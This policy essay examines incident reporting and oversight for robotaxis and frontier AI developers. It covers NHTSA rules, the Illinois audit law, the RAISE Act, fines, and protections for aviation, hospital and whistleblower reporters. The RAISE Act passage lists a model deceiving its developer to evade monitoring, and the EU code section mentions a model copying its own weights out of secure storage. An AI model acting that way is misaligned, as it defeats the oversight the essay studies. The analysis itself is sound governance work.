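The burden can be estimated roughly from NHTSA's figures. The agency expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year and allows two hours for each. If an auditor rechecked 5% of them, or about 456, and each took the company ten hours to gather the logs and video, that would add some 4,600 hours to the industry's estimated 19,208 hours, an increase of 24%. That is a real burden, but only a little over a third of the time NHTSA expects companies to save compared with its previous estimate. The agency would also have to find staff or contractors to do the rechecks.

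NHTSA's remaining argument is that it has other sources, such as police reports and complaints. These work well when a crash has an outside witness, but they are much less useful for finding out when a company's servers first received the data or whether the company's narrative matches the car's log.

The agency also cited the burden on companies when it declined to collect mileage. That added burden looks small for the 67 companies expected to report on automated driving systems. If a monthly mileage figure took each company two hours to prepare, it would add about 1,600 hours a year in total, increasing the industry's current burden by 8%. The objection is stronger for Level 2 systems, since many vehicle models record little about when the system is on.

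NHTSA's other reason, that collecting mileage would change the programme's focus, is weaker. The agency can ask for mileage when it follows up, but having it earlier would help it decide whether to follow up at all. If a robotaxi company's crash reports double, the agency needs the mileage to tell whether the cars have become more dangerous or the fleet has grown.

### The voluntary programme that NHTSA withdrew

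For a time NHTSA planned to obtain more data through its proposed AV STEP programme, which would have been open to manufacturers, fleet operators and companies that fit automated driving systems into vehicles. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), participants could have received exemptions from federal vehicle safety standards in exchange for reporting to the agency and disclosing information to the public. An independent assessor was an "essential element" of the plan.

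NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, saying that too few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, and another industry coalition saw no meaningful benefit. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessor and disagreed about how much oversight to leave to the states. The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted to make the programme compulsory.

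The exemptions were AV STEP's main attraction, and NHTSA was making them easier to get by other routes. It had expanded one exemption programme in April 2025 and simplified another route that June. On the day it withdrew AV STEP, it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls, so their makers would no longer need an exemption from that rule. This may be sensible engineering policy, but it left the agency with less to offer in return for data. AV STEP would also have been voluntary, and the operators with the worst records had the least reason to join.

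### The Illinois audit duty

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that is the first in the United States to require independent safety audits of AI developers. The law covers every developer of a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must be audited. From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's framework requirements. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

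The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must understand the safety of advanced models. The signed report must describe the audit's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material failures to comply. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

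The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text in May, gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may make them read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Illinois, from 2028 |
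|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed price | The developer, whatever the result |
| What the auditor sees | Its own measurements | Its own measurements | Necessary materials, under the developer's security rules |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody is required to |
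| Who sees the report | The factory and the board | The factory and the board | The public and the state, with redactions |

Illinois is closer to the old system on the choices that the trial changed. A developer can't withhold payment for a critical report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The Illinois text also has no equivalent of Gujarat's three-year limit. Publication is an advantage because outsiders can compare reports and notice an auditor who never finds anything wrong.

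DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. NHTSA, by contrast, receives the crash narratives that Tesla hides from the public. The developer must keep the full Illinois report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so a court might still obtain it.

The audit's scope is narrow too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, so a vague framework is easier to satisfy than a precise one. The audit covers the law's section on frameworks, but the duty to report safety incidents is in a separate section. An auditor may look at the developer's process for handling incidents, but the law doesn't require a check that the developer reported every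 one. A hospital's misdiagnoses would fall outside the law unless they were part of a catastrophe.

### Proposals to license auditors and give them more access

A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), this would be the job of the head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and large developers would have to hire one of the licensed "independent verification organizations". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, introduced a bill on audits, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's support for the bill, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require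 independent audits of AI models*, suggests that at least one large laboratory considers the cost bearable.

Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it should not be relied on alone, because the auditors who filed false readings in Gujarat all had certificates. A licensing body would also need to recheck auditors' work and be willing to withdraw licences. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* supports AI audits by comparing them to financial accounting. That comparison calls for similar caution, because Duflo and colleagues cite accounting as another market where the client chooses and pays the auditor.

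How much an audit can establish also depends on the auditors' access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing several versions of a model through the interface that customers use, with limited internal information. A more demanding level takes months and adds unredacted safety documents, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring and partial access to the model's workings. The highest level is continuous verification, designed to detect a company trying to deceive its auditors.

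Readers of an audit report should check how much access the auditors had before reading the conclusion. In a few weeks of testing through the customer interface, auditors could confirm that a published benchmark score is roughly right. To confirm that the laboratory published all its safety tests, they would also need internal records and people they can question about them.

### Automatic data feeds

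A regulator could also take data directly from the system. A robotaxi that detected a collision would send a standard record to the regulator and the company at the same time, before an analyst classified it or a lawyer edited it. NHTSA notes that automated vehicles typically have several sensors and fairly advanced recording equipment, so much of the hardware this needs already exists.

| Form of shading | Audit with access to raw logs | Automatic feed |
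|---|---|---|
| Omission | Can find missing incidents, perhaps a year later | Prevents it for events that trigger the feed |
| Delay | Can establish when the company first had the data | Largely removes it |
| Withholding | Depends on what the auditor may see and publish | Reaches the regulator, but not necessarily the public |
| Favourable classification | Gives a second opinion on sampled cases | Replaces judgement with a fixed trigger |
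| Unfair comparison | Can examine the method | Lets the regulator redo the sum, if the feed includes mileage |
| Not measuring | Can identify what the sensors miss | No help |

The last row describes the feed's main weakness. An operator that chooses the sensors and writes the software that decides what counts as a collision still controls the data. In the earlier example of a bicycle touched by a driverless taxi, a feed that responded only to hard impacts would have sent nothing. The resulting record would omit the same broken wrist as a company's report but look more objective.

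The regulator therefore needs to set the trigger itself, preferably a physical one, such as a given change in speed within a given time. It should also require operators to give notice before changing a sensor or the detection software, and to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Health systems did this when they ran Epic's original sepsis model silently alongside its replacement. An auditor could test the data feed by staging a few light contacts with a dummy bicycle and counting how many appear in it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

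A ledger of the kind NHTSA rejected would protect the data after collection. Each record gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents and from the fingerprint before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(record *i*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

If someone alters or removes record 57, its fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match. A regulator that holds only the latest fingerprint can detect the change without storing any video. A complete ledger of incoming transmissions would have made it much harder for Tesla to overlook the crash data in the Key Largo case, though no ledger can show an event that the car never recorded.

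Automatic feeds also move work from companies to the regulator. NHTSA doesn't want reports of near misses, partly because they would add to companies' burden. With a feed, each report could take a company almost no work, but somebody would still have to separate real dangers from harmless jolts, such as those from potholes. A practical compromise is to send serious events straight to the regulator and leave the rest in a sealed log for auditors to sample.

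### Cost, trade secrets and captured auditors

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform added about $1,300 in costs per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. These estimates are of little use for AI, where both the audits and the harms are different.

Sampling limits the cost more reliably. If 5% of the contacts that an operator logged as "not reportable" should have been reported, an auditor who reviews 59 of the "not reportable" contacts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one misclassified contact, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. The auditor needs about the same number whether the log holds 2,000 contacts or 200,000, so checking a large fleet costs little more than checking a small one. The sample has to come from the operator's full log because the filed reports don't include the contacts that the operator left out.

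Small hospitals would still struggle to pay for an audit, and a shared pool would help them most. For large developers, Illinois already has part of a funding system. The state may charge them fees, divided in proportion, to cover the cost of running its AI safety law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). With a change to the law, Illinois could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

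Trade secrets can justify limiting what the public sees, and sometimes what an auditor can take off site, but they are a poor reason to keep the full report from the regulator. The Illinois amendment already exempts any unredacted audit reports the state obtains from public records requests. Limits on copying make an audit harder to recheck, because a second auditor can't tell what the first one saw. The developer could solve this by keeping a sealed copy of everything it showed the first auditor.

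Capture is the hardest objection to meet because it needn't involve bribes. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to accept a weak explanation, and a small group of specialists may move between auditing laboratories and working for them. Random assignment and central payment remove the hope of being rehired by the client, but not the hope of a job there. Duflo and colleagues also warn that recheckers might collude with auditors over a period longer than the two years they studied. An overseer can make that harder by changing the recheckers regularly and by testing both auditors and recheckers against incidents it already knows about. For example, if police have records of ten crashes that an operator never reported, the overseer can withhold the list and see how many the auditor finds.

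## Setting penalties, liability and protection for people who report

Audits and data feeds make an overseer more likely to find a hidden incident. Whether an operator hides one also depends on what it would lose by being caught or by reporting. Lawmakers can deter concealment with fines and damages, and make reporting safer with lower penalties, confidentiality and protection for employees. The new laws on AI incidents do a little of both.

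### What AI companies must report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rules | What counts | Who decides | Deadline | Applies from |
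|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same incidents | The developer, but the deadline can start before it decides | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The developer | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
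| EU, most capable models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025 |

New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. As in Illinois, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.
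3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth kind can occur without harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. It probably would not have to report one patient's death from a chatbot's bad medical advice either.

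New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. The developer therefore can't delay the deadline by postponing its decision. NHTSA's rule for crashes is stricter, because an unverified allegation is enough to trigger it. Under Section 1422, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but doesn't have to, so the section wouldn't have required Cruise to add the dragging to its first account. A separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply in a similar case.

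In both states, members of the public can also report incidents. New York's oversight office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. New York will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028.

The European definition is much broader. According to Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's draft guidance includes indirect harm, such as when a doctor acts on a wrong analysis by the software. The developer must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, so a developer that blames the doctor may conclude that it has nothing to report. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the developer to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the cause. The draft guidance would have the operator inform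 the developer within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

Article 73 is in a part of the AI Act that formally applied from August 2026, but the rules defining a high-risk system start later. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* therefore gives the later dates for the Article 73 duty too, and lists the guidance as still a draft.

Even then, the duty will mostly not cover medical devices and cars, the two industries with the most field data. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act will require companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and they will report physical harm under the existing device rules. The Act also leaves cars mostly to vehicle regulations. A European overseer who wants crash or misdiagnosis reports will have to look for them under those device and vehicle rules.

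Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already must report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Unlike the American laws, the code applies even if no one was hurt. Companies that sign also agree to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

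### The detection rates that real fines would need

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally set these ceilings at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's ceiling is $1 million per violation.

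In the break-even model, shading data pays if full reporting costs more than the probability of detection multiplied by the sum of the fine and the cost of lost trust. The table applies real fines to the invented robotaxi company, for which full reporting costs $4 million and lost trust would cost $19 million. The RAISE Act would not cover such a company, but using one example makes the fines easier to compare.

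| Fine | Amount | Detection rate needed, fine alone | Detection rate needed, fine and lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | None is enough | 20% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | None is enough | 18% |
| Cruise's federal penalties | $2 million | None is enough | 19% |
| RAISE Act as first passed, first violation | $10 million | 40% | 14% |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | 13% | 8% |
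| NHTSA's maximum for a related series | $139 million | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| EU, 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The EU figure comes from the ceiling for general-purpose models, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The actual penalty may be lower. NHTSA settled with Cruise for $1.5 million, so an operator that expects similar treatment will not plan for a $139 million penalty.

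If concealment has a 10% chance of being detected, a $1 million fine deters it only when honest reporting would cost the company less than $100,000. Companies that face this fine have annual revenue above $500 million, so they take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If reporting an incident would delay a new model and cost a laboratory $40 million, a 20% chance of detection would deter concealment only if being caught cost at least $200 million in total, including the $1 million fine.

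Every frontier developer in New York has to report incidents, but the penalties in New York State Senate (2026) apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one above the revenue threshold. A start-up with a sufficiently large model would break the law by hiding an incident but wouldn't face a fine under this law.

New York's chance of detecting a hidden incident is hard to estimate because its office is new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Comparing incident reports with other states would help, since it would reveal an incident that a developer reported in California but not in New York.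 The RAISE Act already lets the office pass reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Charging less to those who report

Raising fines is one way to change the operator's calculation. Another is to fine people less if they report their own harmful acts than if they are caught, an approach Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

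Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, so its expected penalty is $2 million. If the state charges $1.9 million to any factory that reports its own spill, reporting becomes slightly cheaper than hiding. The factory still has almost as much reason to prevent spills, because each one costs it $1.9 million instead of an expected $2 million. The state saves the expense of investigating factories that report, and those factories pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

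If the robotaxi company is caught hiding a crash, it loses $20 million in fines and lost trust. At a 25% detection rate, hiding has an expected cost of $5 million and reporting costs $4 million, so the state could fine a company that reports up to $1 million without discouraging it from reporting. At 20%, the two costs are equal, so any fine would discourage reporting. At 10%, hiding costs only $2 million, so the regulator would have to make reporting $2 million cheaper. Promising that a single reported crash won't delay a permit would cut the cost of reporting by $3 million, to $1 million. The regulator could then fine companies that report just under $1 million. A crash would still cost the company nearly $2 million, so it would have almost as much reason as before to avoid one.

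Reducing penalties for companies that report their own incidents has limits. A regulator can't promise to ignore a crash that reveals a dangerous fault. It also has to keep looking for hidden incidents, because the discount works only while hiding them remains risky. And a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

The RAISE Act has no such discount. An honest report might reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, which carries a maximum fine of $1 million. If the developer hid the incident and the state found out, failing to report could count as a second violation and raise the maximum to $4 million. Counting only fines, and assuming the maximum each time, hiding the incident is cheaper on average if the chance of detection is below 25%. The attorney general could ask for less from a developer that came forward, since the penalty depends on the severity of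 the violation, but the developer can't count on it.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

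The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names, return a dated slip as proof of the report and publish many accounts in a searchable database. The aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement unless they describe accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the mistake was unintentional and the person had no other violation in the past five years.

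The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Some of that growth came from more flights and from electronic filing. Denmark provides a sharper comparison. In 2001 it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and largely free of punishment, and the total rose from about 15 a year to 980. That rise exaggerates the effect, because controllers began to report many kinds of minor event. But reports of aircraft coming too close together also roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, and the real number of such events probably did not triple in a year.

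The public loses the ability to compare airlines, because the published reports don't identify them. No one can calculate a reliable rate from the reports either, because they are voluntary. Victims lose less than one might expect, because the protection doesn't cover accidents and investigators publish their accident findings separately.

The same division could work for robotaxis, with public reports of injuries and confidential reports of near misses, which NHTSA doesn't collect. But a robotaxi company would lack a pilot's reasons to report a near miss on an empty street. A pilot protects her own licence by filing a report, and she knows that another crew or a controller may report the same event. The EU code calls for AI developers to provide data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, so regulators would get no warning before harm occurs.

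### Legal privilege for hospital safety reports

A 2005 US law lets a hospital send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. Patients who sue generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court, and regulators face similar limits. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or information that the hospital must report under other laws.

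There is little direct evidence that this privilege increased reporting. The health department's inspector general examined harm to Medicare patients in October 2008, shortly before the federal rules took effect, when nearly every state already protected some internal hospital reviews. Hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events, and staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Fear of lawsuits can't explain those omissions, so privilege won't fix them. Errors by AI software are even easier to overlook.

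A patient whose stroke was missed can get her scans and question the doctor under oath, but she may never see the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a state constitutional right to records of medical errors. In 2017, the state's supreme court held that the federal privilege for patient safety records doesn't cover error reports that Florida law requires hospitals to keep.

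With clinical AI, the privilege could hide more than lawmakers intended, because a hospital might record the software's score, its version and the alert threshold only in its safety analysis and not in the medical record. If a legislature extends the privilege to AI incidents, it should list such data as facts that patients and regulators can always obtain, and protect only what staff write about the causes.

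### Employees who report

Employees who report to an overseer raise the probability of detection without any increase in fines. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden incident and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. That is enough to deter the invented robotaxi company even with a $1 million fine. With 100 people, roughly the number who knew about the dragging at Cruise before the first briefings, the chance would be 87%. These figures are probably too high, because employees influence one another's decisions to report, and a company that frightens one of them is likely to frighten most.

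According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "creates enhanced whistleblower protections". It prohibits retaliation against employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a breach of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who sees a misleading safety figure, or a contractor who labels data, would have to rely on older, more general laws.

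The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and many contractors who reveal what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial danger to the public. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code still considered the legal protection limited and asked the Commission for a dedicated channel for reports about AI. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

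Whistleblower protection also tends to depend on a suspected violation or a serious danger, but much shading is lawful. An engineer who reveals that her company saves video only after hard impacts may be exposing a lawful choice. To be protected, she would then need to argue that the missing data endanger the public.

US vehicle safety law goes further by rewarding whistleblowers. Those whose evidence leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In 2021 a former Hyundai engineer received more than $24 million. For a penalty the size of Cruise's settlement with NHTSA, the reward would be between $150,000 and $450,000. The RAISE Act offers no reward, and its $1 million cap on a first fine would limit even a 30% reward to $300,000.

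Companies and their employees can also have conflicting incentives to report. Angelucci and Han point out that schemes offering companies a lower penalty in exchange for a report often protect the employees involved too, while schemes for employees who report by themselves are rare. A remote operator who drove a robotaxi into a fence may therefore get leniency only if the company reports the crash. An overseer could remove that dependence by offering leniency directly to the operator.

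### Does wider liability improve the data?

Wider liability can expose data that would otherwise stay hidden, as in the Key Largo case, where a lawsuit uncovered crash data that Tesla had told the court it didn't have. But it can also discourage operators from putting findings in writing. In some cybersecurity investigations, lawyers told experts not to write final reports. Which effect is larger depends largely on whether victims would learn about the failure without the operator's help.

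Higher damages can discourage operators from reporting errors that victims would not otherwise discover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislature increases the damages for an injury by $10 million. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi knows what hit him and might have a 90% chance of suing whether or not the company files a candid report. The increase gives the company more reason to drive safely but adds little to the cost of candour. A patient whose stroke the software missed might have a 50% chance of suing if the hospital tells her about the error, but only a 5% chance if it doesn't. The increase therefore adds $4.5 million (45% of $10 million) to the hospital's expected cost of telling her.

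Candid reporting may also lower the chance of a lawsuit. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation in 2001, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Openness may not have been the cause, because this was a single health system with no comparison group and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. But the result doesn't support the fear that admitting errors must bring more claims.

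The RAISE Act doesn't settle whether AI developers' reports can be used against them in court. It creates no new right to sue, but leaves existing rights in place. Journalists can't get the reports through public records requests, but a plaintiff may still be able to demand the developer's own copy in court. A cautious lawyer will therefore want the report to be short. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies but doesn't stop a court from considering the facts in it.

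Courts could also make deleting data less rewarding for operators by letting jurors assume that lost data were unfavourable. But under US federal rules, a judge can give jurors that instruction about lost electronic data only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. The instruction therefore doesn't cover operators that lost data through carelessness or never recorded them. If the law required robotaxis to save video of every contact, however light, and allowed the same assumption whenever the video was missing, failing to record would no longer be an operator's safest choice.
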